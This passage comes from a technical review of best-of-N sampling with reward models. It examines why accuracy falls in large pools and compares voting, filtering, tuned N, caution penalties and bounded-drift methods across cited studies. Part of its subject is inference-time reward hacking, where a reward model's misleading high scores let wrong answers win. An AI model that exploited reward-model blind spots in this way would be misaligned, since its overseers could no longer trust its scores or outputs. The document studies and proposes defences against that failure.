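It added between 0.02 and 2.3 points to the vote. On HumanEval it lowered the score, from 92.46% for the vote after ten tests to 90.05% with the larger reward model.

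Filtering with ten tests makes selection easier for any rule, because correct programs are no longer rare among those left. With random sets of ten tests, Orlanski and colleagues report false positive rates of 60% for the 1.5B generator and 51% for the 3B one. These are presumably the percentages of surviving programs that are wrong, since tests that accepted half of all wrong programs could not have removed 90% of the pool. One random test did nearly as well as any other, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of tests.

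Every comparison uses best-of-64, so these figures don't show how accuracy changes with N, or whether filtering makes accuracy rise with N instead of fall.

### Voting among the highest-ranked solutions

Cobbe and colleagues changed the selection rule by having the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions per problem, it worked best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. The best number of voters grew much more slowly than the pool, so their share of the solutions fell from 3–5% to about 1%.

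Voting among the 30 top-scoring responses protects against a wrong answer that appears only once. That answer would win under top-score selection if it ranked first, but it gets only one of the 30 votes. A wrong answer that appears 15 times will probably still win, so voting doesn't protect against common wrong answers that the verifier also scores highly.

The invented three-bin verifier shows how large the difference can be. Its accuracy fell to 20% in large pools because four out of five top-bin responses were wrong. If those wrong responses all gave different answers, a vote among the top-bin responses would almost always choose the correct answer in a large enough pool. But if more than a quarter of them agreed on one wrong answer, that answer would win instead. Top-score selection would be right 20% of the time in both cases because the reward scores are identical.

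### Majority-of-the-Bests

Voting among a fixed number of top-ranked solutions, such as 30, gives the first and the thirtieth equal weight and ignores the thirty-first. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, propose a smoother version. Their method draws thousands of random subsets of size m, with replacement, from the N responses and takes the highest-scoring response from each. It then returns the most common answer among these winners. The method needs no extra responses or scores.

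The same procedure is a weighted vote in which each response's weight is its chance of winning a subset. The response at rank i has the weight

$$\left(\frac{N-i+1}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{N-i}{N}\right)^m$$

With N = 128 and m = 11, about the square root of N, the top response gets 8.3% of the vote and the top 30 together get 95%. Two correct responses at ranks 5 and 6, with a combined weight of 11.5%, would beat a wrong answer given only by the top response. If m were equal to N, the top response would get 63% of the vote and always win, so the method would be the same as best-of-N.

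Rakhsha and colleagues tested it with three language models, two reward models and five benchmarks, and it beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. These are the MATH-500 results for 128 responses:

| Reward model and generator | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| ArmoRM, Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
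| ArmoRM, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.6% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| GRM, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| GRM, Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 52.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| GRM, Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

The method's largest gain over best-of-N is 11 points, but an ordinary majority vote, which ignores the reward model, already provides nine of them. The ordinary vote beats best-of-N in five of the six rows. The method's advantage over that vote, two to five points, better measures what the reward scores contribute.

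The method works when best-of-N is unreliable but still chooses the correct answer more often than any other. Such cases are common. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success. On one of them, its chance never reached 80%, however large the pool. Taking the answer that best-of-N chooses most often turns a 60% chance of success into near certainty, but it turns a 30% chance into near-certain failure if best-of-N chooses some wrong answer more often.

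A second drawback is that each winner comes from m responses instead of N. Rakhsha and colleagues found that this mattered most where the generator rarely produced the correct answer but the reward model was good at identifying it. On such questions, a single high-scoring response is often correct, and a vote discards it. The gains elsewhere suggest that many of best-of-N's mistakes vary from pool to pool, as expected with isolated distractors. However, the comparisons don't show that these mistakes become more common as N grows.

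### Dropping rare answers first

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses popularity as a filter instead of a vote. The method groups responses by final answer, drops answers that appear in less than a certain share of the responses, and picks the remaining answer with the highest reward.

They tested it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the generator and AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. With 500 responses per problem on MATH-500, even a very low threshold helped:

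| Minimum share of responses | Minimum number out of 500 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (best-of-N) | 1 | 83.6% |
| 0.3% | 2 | 86.0% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 86.8% |
| 0.7% | 4 | 86.6% |
| 1.1% | 6 | 86.6% |
| 1.5% | 8 | 87.4% |

Dropping only the answers that appeared once raised the score by 2.4 points, or 12 problems, which is most of the total improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that such answers were being selected. The advantage over an ordinary majority vote, which scored 86.4%, is much less certain because it is at most five problems and comes from the best of several thresholds tried on the same benchmark.

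On AIME 2024, Di and colleagues varied the number of sampled responses, N, from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N's accuracy tended to fall as N increased, while the new method's accuracy stayed roughly steady and was higher than best-of-N's from 200 responses onwards. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The "best-of-N" in these comparisons is also unusual because it scores each answer by the average reward of all responses that give it. This puts common answers at a disadvantage. Suppose a correct answer appears 100 times, with scores averaging one standard deviation above those of wrong answers, and 20 wrong answers appear once each. If scores are normally distributed, at least one of the 20 will beat the correct answer's average 97% of the time. Ordinary best-of-N would usually select the correct answer, because it would use the highest of that answer's 100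 scores instead of their average. Larger samples add more rare answers but barely change a common answer's average. The averaging may therefore explain part of the decline on AIME and part of the gain from dropping rare answers on MATH-500.

Di and colleagues justify the filter with a worst-case argument. A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer that makes up one response in 1,000 can have an error of 1 and add only 0.001 to the average squared error. But if the average squared error is ε² and an answer makes up at least a share α of the model's responses, the error in its reward is at most ε/√α. With ε² = 0.001 and a threshold of 1.5%, the error for any answer above the threshold is at most 0.26.

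From this, they prove that for any N one can construct a case where the loss from best-of-N is at least proportional to √(Nε²), until it reaches a constant. The loss from their own method has an upper bound that does not grow with N, as long as the threshold suits the problem. The constructed cases show how much loss a reward model with a given average error could cause under best-of-N, but not how often real reward models cause it.

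If the correct answer appears in 0.5% of responses, a filter with a 1.5% threshold will usually remove it, and sampling more responses makes its removal more certain. A popular wrong answer with a high reward passes the filter and still gets selected. Like any vote, the filter also needs short final answers that a program can match.

### Choosing N from labelled data

The simplest change is to keep top-score selection but stop sampling at the best pool size. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It needs a calibration set of responses with known true quality, which the early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues does not.

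The method first replaces each reward score with its percentile u, the fraction of responses that score lower. If r(u) is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected quality of best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

HedgeTune then looks for the n at which this stops changing, which is where

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for roughly the top 1/n of scores and negative for the rest. At n = 100, a larger pool therefore helps if the top 1% of responses by score are better than those scored a little lower.

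Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point, however true quality varies with the score. This is too general as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. Expected quality is then 0.41 with one response, 0.63 with four, 0.29 with 25 and 0.63 again with 100, and it approaches 1 after that. The equation has two solutions in this case, and one of them is the worst pool size in the region. The theorem does hold if true quality itself turns at most once as the score rises, which matches the result Gui and colleagues proved.

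In one test, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately created misleading top scores. They scored 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt with a trained reward model and set true quality equal to the score, except in the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, where higher scores meant lower quality. True quality first rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even with only the top 5% reversed, *soft best-of-n*, which picks a response at random with more weight on higher scores, gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n from about 50 responses onwards.

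This test shows that a fault confined to the highest scores is enough to make selection worse as more responses are sampled. A pool of 14 has about an even chance of containing a response from the top 5%. But the researchers added the fault themselves, so the test cannot show whether trained reward models have it.

In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, treating a larger reward model's scores as true quality. They trained small reward models on the larger model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to select from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as the number of sampled responses, n, increased, and a well-chosen n avoided the fall. In others, the small model's scores matched the larger model's so poorly that sampling a single response gave the best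 result.

Finding the best n is useful, but it reveals little about why performance declines beyond it. Limiting the pool to that n also misses correct answers that only a larger pool would contain. Because the peak differs between problems, a single n chosen for a whole benchmark will be too small for some problems and too large for others.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would combine the controlled pools of Bateni and colleagues with a reward model that scores each response separately. For each problem, it would keep the same correct candidates and add only wrong ones. Accuracy can never rise as wrong candidates are added, so the useful comparison is with choosing a response at random.

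With one correct candidate and m wrong ones, a random pick succeeds with probability 1/(m + 1). Let ℓ(y) be how many times more common the score y is among correct answers than among wrong ones. The formula for a fixed pool can then take this form:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct pick})}{1/(m+1)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(M_{m+1})\right]$$

M<sub>m+1</sub> is the highest score among m + 1 wrong answers, so it cannot fall as m grows. If a higher score is always stronger evidence that an answer is correct, the verifier's advantage over random choice therefore never shrinks as m grows. If the advantage does shrink, some higher scores must be weaker evidence of correctness than some lower scores.

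The three-bin verifier and the normal-score verifier with the same AUC show the difference:

| Wrong candidates | Random choice | Normal-score verifier | Three-bin verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 74% (1.5 times random) | 74% (1.5 times) |
| 9 | 10% | 31% (3.1 times) | 16% (1.6 times) |
| 99 | 1% | 6.8% (6.8 times) | 0.6% (0.6 times) |

Accuracy falls steeply for both verifiers, but the three-bin verifier ends up worse than random choice. In sampled pools, this is the verifier whose accuracy eventually drops below that of a single response.

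The test requires little new computation. Each response keeps the same score in every pool, so researchers can draw all the pools from one large sample per problem. The sets of 10,000 responses that Yano and colleagues scored would be big enough. Each pool should include far fewer wrong candidates than are available, or a single response will decide the result. Giving the same pools to a judge that reads all the candidates together would show how much accuracy that judge loses on them.

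One could also add a single kind of wrong answer at a time, such as programs with one-character bugs, programs that solve a different problem, or responses unlike the training data. The kinds that reduce the verifier's advantage most would be the ones it wrongly ranks at the top.

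## Experiments on whether unfamiliar candidates cause the errors

According to the last part of the distractor account, the reward model selects wrong answers from large pools because they are unlike anything in its training data. If a language model writes its responses independently, a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one unusual response, although each response is as likely to be unusual as in a smaller pool. If 1% of responses are unusual, the chance of having at least one is 27.5% in a pool of 32 and 63% in a pool of 100.

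An unusual response lowers accuracy only if it is wrong and outscores the correct ones. Suppose that 99% of responses behave as they did for the normal-score verifier in the three-bin comparison, with a pass@1 of 30%, and that the unusual 1% are all wrong. Accuracy then depends on how many of the unusual responses outscore everything else:

| N | Chance of an unusual response | Accuracy if none do | If a tenth do | If all do |
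| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 16 | 15% | 66% | 65% | 56% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 72% | 70% | 52% |
| 64 | 47% | 77% | 72% | 40% |

Unusual responses are equally common in the last three columns, but the final column is the only one where accuracy has fallen by the time N reaches 64. To test the claim, one must therefore know how the reward model scores these responses and how often they are correct, as well as how common they are.

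Researchers use "unfamiliar" in two senses. A response can be unlike the reward model's training data, or it can be rare among the generator's responses. It may be unfamiliar in only one sense. For example, if the reward model was trained on another language model's solutions, even the generator's most typical response may be unlike the training data.

### A reward model trained on more and more data

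The clearest published claim that unfamiliar candidates cause a decline concerns software agents. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter reward model on between 500 and 100,000 agent trajectories. The model scores trajectories as Pan and colleagues' verifier does, but also takes the resulting patch as input. To test it, they had an agent attempt each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 32 times.

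Reward models trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally selected better patches as the pool grew, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 selected worse ones. Shum and colleagues' explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a trajectory unlike the training data, and a single wrong trajectory with a very high score is enough to make the selection fail. But they did not measure how much any trajectory differed from the training data.

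More training data also makes a reward model better at judging ordinary trajectories. With 100,000 examples, the scores of successful and failed attempts overlapped less than with small training sets. The *expected calibration error* was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. This error is the average gap between mean score and actual success rate across groups of trajectories with similar scores. A model trained on a few hundred examples may have learned a crude rule, such as giving a high score whenever the agent declares success, and such a rule can score even ordinary failures highly.

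Selection uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration does not by itself explain the decline. When Shum and colleagues trained on eight failures for every success, the calibration error on attempts by the agent model Qwen3-Coder-Max was 0.541, even higher than the figure for 500 examples. Selection from 32 attempts still solved 70.6% of issues, versus 67.0% for a single attempt.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to testing whether unfamiliar candidates cause the errors. They trained reward models on trajectories from the agent model under test, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from a mixture of the two. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, training on the agent's own trajectories should help considerably.

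| Training trajectories | Qwen3-Coder-Flash, best of 32 | Qwen3-Coder-Max, best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the same agent model | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| From Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Mixture | 59.6% | 70.2% |

The advantage was 0.4 percentage points for each agent, or two issues out of 500. The collection of training issues made a larger difference, with results for Qwen3-Coder-Flash ranging from 58.4% to 61.2% across three collections. Two early versions of the reward model, each trained on 20,000 trajectories, also performed similarly. The one trained on several agent models and collections improved selection by 4.7 points, and the one trained only on Claude's attempts at one collection improved it by 4.5, although the second one's training data also had a different balance of successes and failures.

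This is only moderate evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause. Trajectories from two models in the same agent software may look much alike, and both training sets may lack the rare trajectories that matter most. Pan and colleagues found a larger benefit from training on an agent's own trajectories, but they also used more training data. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the number of examples fixed, changing only their variety, and plotting accuracy against pool size.

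The finished reward model raised the success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, with calibration errors of about 0.05. It also beat the other verifiers on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent model that was not used to generate any of the reward model's training data.

### Penalising unusual responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimated how unusual each response was and lowered its score accordingly. They call the method *caution* because it reverses a technique that rewards a learning agent for exploring unfamiliar situations.

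The method starts from the first ten layers of the reward model, which turn a response y into a list of numbers, T(y). A second network, P, learns to reproduce these numbers for up to 5,000 of the generator's own answers to GSM8K training problems. It should reproduce them well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as the penalty:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2$$

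Here r̂ is the reward score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers put the score and the penalty on the same scale before combining them.

They sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, a small reward model. The table gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
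| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward score | 79.3 → 71.5% | 11.5 → 8.5% | 17.3 → 1.7% |
| Smallest penalty | 81.3 → 80.3% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 22.9 → 22.1% |
| Adjusted score | 82.6 → 81.1% | 12.3 → 10.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone lost almost eight points after its peak, far more than the stated margins of error. Two small Skywork reward models also declined. The adjusted score lost only 1.5 points and was 9.6 points more accurate at 512 responses. (The paper's larger figure, a 15.5% improvement, compares the best result with caution to the reward model's result at 512.)

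These results are evidence that the wrong answers selected from large pools share something that can be detected without knowing which answers are correct. The ablations show that the reward model's internal features matter. When the second network learned to reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy at 512 responses reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same penalty strength. A more elaborate second network reproduced the reward model's features more closely, but accuracy at the largest pool size was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that the elaborate network also reproduced the features of unusual responses too well.

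It is less clear what the penalty detects. The prompt required answers to end with four hash signs and a number, and many of the penalised answers lack this ending. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked response out of 1,000 was wrong and also ended in ordinary prose. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a correct, short and properly formatted response from 976th to first.

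The penalised answers often contain mistakes that small language models commonly make. One problem in the appendix asks for the repayment on a $100 loan after three months at 2% interest a month, and the high-scoring wrong answer treats the monthly rate as an annual one. Another gives a total of 50 birds for two days, and the wrong answer counts 50 on each day. The penalty may have responded to the missing ending instead, and a response can lack an ending whether its reasoning is right or wrong.

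Formatting may also account for part of the decline itself. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems many responses contain the correct number but not in the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. This suggests that their grading rejected correct answers with the wrong ending. The low scores on MATH-500 are consistent with this. No selection rule scored above 13.6% there, while in Bay and Yearick's data a single response from a model in the same family, with a third as many parameters, was right about 27% of the time. The accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also far below what guessing should achieve, since many of its questions offer only a few possible answers. The limit of 500 or 1,024 tokens per response could also contribute, because it cut some responses off.

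Another problem for the distractor account is that the penalty measures distance from the generator's usual GSM8K answers, not from the reward model's training data. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model underrates properly formatted answers because their style differs from the one most common in its training data. If so, the wrong answers it selects are closer to that data than the correct answers it passes over.

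On the harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing responses by the unfamiliarity penalty alone was more accurate than combining it with the reward score. This also counts against the simple account that the reward model is reliable on familiar responses and misleading only on unusual ones. If that were true, the reward score should still help once the penalty has lowered the rank of unusual responses. However, the second network was trained only on GSM8K, so it may have judged unfamiliarity poorly on other tasks.

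The paper's theorem does not settle the question. It assumes that the reward score equals true quality plus an irrelevant part, that both are linear functions of a response's features, and that the features follow a normal distribution. If the two parts are independent with standard deviations σ and s, the expected quality of the best-of-N response is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\sigma^2}} \times \text{the best quality in the pool, on average}$$

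With s = σ, best-of-N captures about 71% of what a perfect selector would, while caution's share approaches 100%. But best-of-N captures the same share at every N, and the best quality in the pool keeps rising as N grows, so best-of-N never gets worse in this model. The theorem gives a reason to penalise the irrelevant part, but it doesn't reproduce the decline that caution is supposed to fix.

### Limiting how far selection can drift

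Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward model is accurate on average over the generator's own distribution of responses, with a mean squared error of ε². Its errors can still be large on rare responses, and choosing from a large pool can make those responses common among the ones selected.

A kind of response with probability q can win only if it is in the pool, which happens with probability at most Nq. Selection can therefore make it at most N times as common as before. The squared error, averaged over the winners, is then at most Nε², and the average error is at most √(Nε²). For answers that are simply right or wrong, this leads to a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of always returning a correct answer:

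$$\text{loss} \lesssim e^{-N/C} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\text{pass@1}}$$

The symbol ≲ means the bound omits constant factors. The exponential term accounts for pools without a correct answer, and the square root for errors in the scores. With a pass@1 of 10% and ε² = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.40 for 10 responses, 0.08 for 50, 0.10 for 100 and 0.32 for 1,000. The guarantee therefore improves and then weakens as N grows. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the actual loss grows like √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. These cases are much like those of Di and colleagues.

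When quality comes in degrees, a more general C measures how much more often a good target policy would give its preferred responses than the generator does. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage*, which is not the same as pass@N. They proved that no method using only samples and scores can guarantee a loss smaller than about √(Cε²), while best-of-N with the ideal N can guarantee only about (Cε²)<sup>1/3</sup>. If Cε² is 0.001, these losses are roughly 0.03 and 0.10. The gap disappears for right-or-wrong answers, where best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

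Their own method achieves the better guarantee by choosing at random among the high-scoring responses. It gives each response scoring above a cut-off κ a weight of (r̂ − κ)/β, where β controls how cautious the method is and κ is set so that the average weight is 1. For five responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and β = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.47, and the top three have probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the top response's probability to 90%. For a given β, the maximum possible weight does not grow with N, so sampling more responses cannot keep making a rare error more likely to be chosen.

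In the experiments, Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per question and tested four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, for best-of-N with 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini and then for their method:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
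| Gemma-RM | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The researchers' method did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the stated margins overlap in every comparison except OASST on GSM8K. The comparisons also favour their method, because the researchers chose its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

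The four reward models scored responses from the same generator, so rare responses were equally rare for all of them. OASST, the smallest of the four and the main reward model in the caution experiments, was the only one that made best-of-N less accurate than a single response. Rarity under the generator is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. The loss also depends on how the reward model scores rare responses, which could differ because of its training data, its size or the quality of its labels.

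Avoiding the decline with this method provides little evidence about whether unfamiliar responses cause the errors. The method selects responses using only their scores, so a bizarre response and an ordinary one with the same score are equally likely to be selected. It should protect against isolated errors whether the response is bizarre or ordinary.

### The reply in defence of best-of-N

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that well-tuned best-of-N is better than the earlier theory implied. It points out that in the earlier experiments, best-of-N with the ideal N mostly outperformed the more complicated method, either by being more accurate or by using fewer samples. The 8,192-response table above can't confirm this because N was not tuned there.

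In their new theoretical results, they measure success by *win rate* instead of average quality. The win rate is the probability that the selected response is better than an ordinary one, counting ties as half. Similarly, they measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two sampled responses incorrectly. An advantage of this error measure is that, like best-of-N, it is unaffected by rescaling the scores. Under these definitions, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For right-or-wrong answers, win rate and accuracy are equivalent, and the result agrees with the earlier one.

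Sriraman and Block accept that accuracy can fall when N is too large. Their guarantee for best-of-N contains an error term that grows in proportion to N. To remove this dependence, they propose choosing at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the responses. With M = 10, the system picks one of the top 10 responses out of 100, or one of the top 100 out of 1,000. Sampling more responses then gives a better estimate of where the top tenth begins without making the selection more extreme.

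In the three-bin verifier example, the method's accuracy depends heavily on M. With very large pools, best-of-N is right 20% of the time, choosing from the top half is right 51% of the time, and choosing from the top quarter is right 47% of the time. The top tenth consists entirely of the misleading top bin, so M = 10 gives 20% again. The method removes the dependence on N, but choosing M still requires finding out how far up the ranking the scores can be trusted. In this example, the method works without any information on whether the misleading responses are unfamiliar.

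### Changing the problems or the generator

Other experiments tested reward models on unfamiliar problems instead of looking for unfamiliar responses within a pool. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) used arithmetic puzzles in which a language model must combine N integers to reach the target K, so a program can check every answer. With five responses per puzzle, a reward model selected almost as well as a perfect checker on familiar puzzles. The gap between the reward model and the perfect checker was much larger on puzzles outside the training distribution, especially with 20 responses.

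Unfamiliar puzzles clearly made the reward model worse, but the experiment doesn't show that they made accuracy fall as the pool grew. The gap between any imperfect selector and a perfect checker usually widens with more responses. The researchers tested pools of 20 responses only on unfamiliar puzzles, so there is no matching figure for familiar ones.

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) used reward models trained on a weaker model's solutions to select from a stronger model's solutions. The reward models that judge whole solutions became less accurate, and in one test 64 responses did not give the best result. The paper suggests that a reward model may mark a step as bad because the weaker model could never complete a solution from there. Unfamiliarity would then hurt by lowering the scores of correct answers, whereas in the distractor account it raises the scores of wrong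 ones. The stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot, even one familiar with them.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures this more directly. It compares language models trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, at several settings of a parameter that limits how far training can move the model. For each model, it measures how far the responses lie, in the reward model's internal representation, from the average of a sample of the reward model's training examples. It also measures how much several reward models disagree about the responses.

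As the limit became tighter, the responses moved closer to the training data, yet the reward models disagreed more. Ranking the settings by distance gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by uncertainty. The paper attributes the disagreement to a lack of diversity in the responses rather than to distance. This is a reason not to treat a reward model's uncertainty as a measure of unfamiliarity. The result does not test best-of-N, because the figures compare whole language models rather than candidates in one pool, and disagreement among reward models is not the same as error. Distance from an average is also an imprecise measure of unfamiliarity, because a response can be close to the average of the training data and still resemble none of the examples.

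### Unfamiliarity or ordinary scoring noise?

In the rival explanation, the wrong answers are ordinary ones, like many the reward model has seen, but their scores vary more than those of correct answers. This is enough to make accuracy rise and then fall, as the earlier examples with unequal spreads showed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) offers a similar explanation. In its experiments, sampling more responses usually improved the result, with some exceptions on GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, which the paper suggests may be due to noise in the reward model.

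Noise alone is not a complete explanation either, because accuracy keeps improving with N if the noise has light tails and affects correct and wrong answers equally. The rival account must therefore also explain why wrong answers get more of the very high scores. Small bugs are one possible reason, because they let some ordinary wrong programs score as high as correct ones while others score badly.

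Both explanations predict the same accuracy curve, and on both of them voting, more training data and less extreme selection should help. To tell them apart, one needs a measure of each response's distance from the reward model's training data that uses neither its score nor its correctness. The predictions then differ:

| Measurement | If unfamiliarity causes the errors | If familiar wrong answers merely vary more |
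| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance of winning wrong answers, compared with other wrong answers to the same problem | Winners are farther away | About the same |
| Scores of wrong answers at different distances | More very high scores at greater distances | Same distribution at every distance |
| Accuracy in large pools after removing the most distant 1% of responses | Clearly higher than after removing a random 1% | About the same as after removing a random 1% |
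| Retraining with a fixed number of examples, some chosen for their distance | The decline shrinks | No better than with random examples |

Researchers need to control for length and formatting separately. In the GSM8K experiment, for example, they could keep only responses with the required ending and test whether the penalty still helps. For the retraining test, they should choose the extra examples by distance alone, not by score as Lightman and colleagues did.

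Experimenters can also change a response's familiarity without changing whether it is right, for instance by translating it. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested shifts of this kind, including changes of language, in prompts and responses separately. It measured how often a reward model preferred the better of two responses and how well calibrated its confidence was. The effect on best-of-N depends on whether such changes push some wrong answers to the very top of the reward model's ranking.

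The two explanations can also both be partly right, since unfamiliar responses may be one of several groups whose scores vary a lot. Large stored pools would make it possible to estimate their contribution by measuring how often the selected response is among the 1% of responses to each problem that lie farthest from the reward model's training data. If distance is unrelated to score, this should happen about 1% of the time at every pool size. If the farthest responses tend to get the highest scores, they should be selected more often as the pool grows, up to a maximum of 27.5% of the time with 32 responses and 63% with 100.
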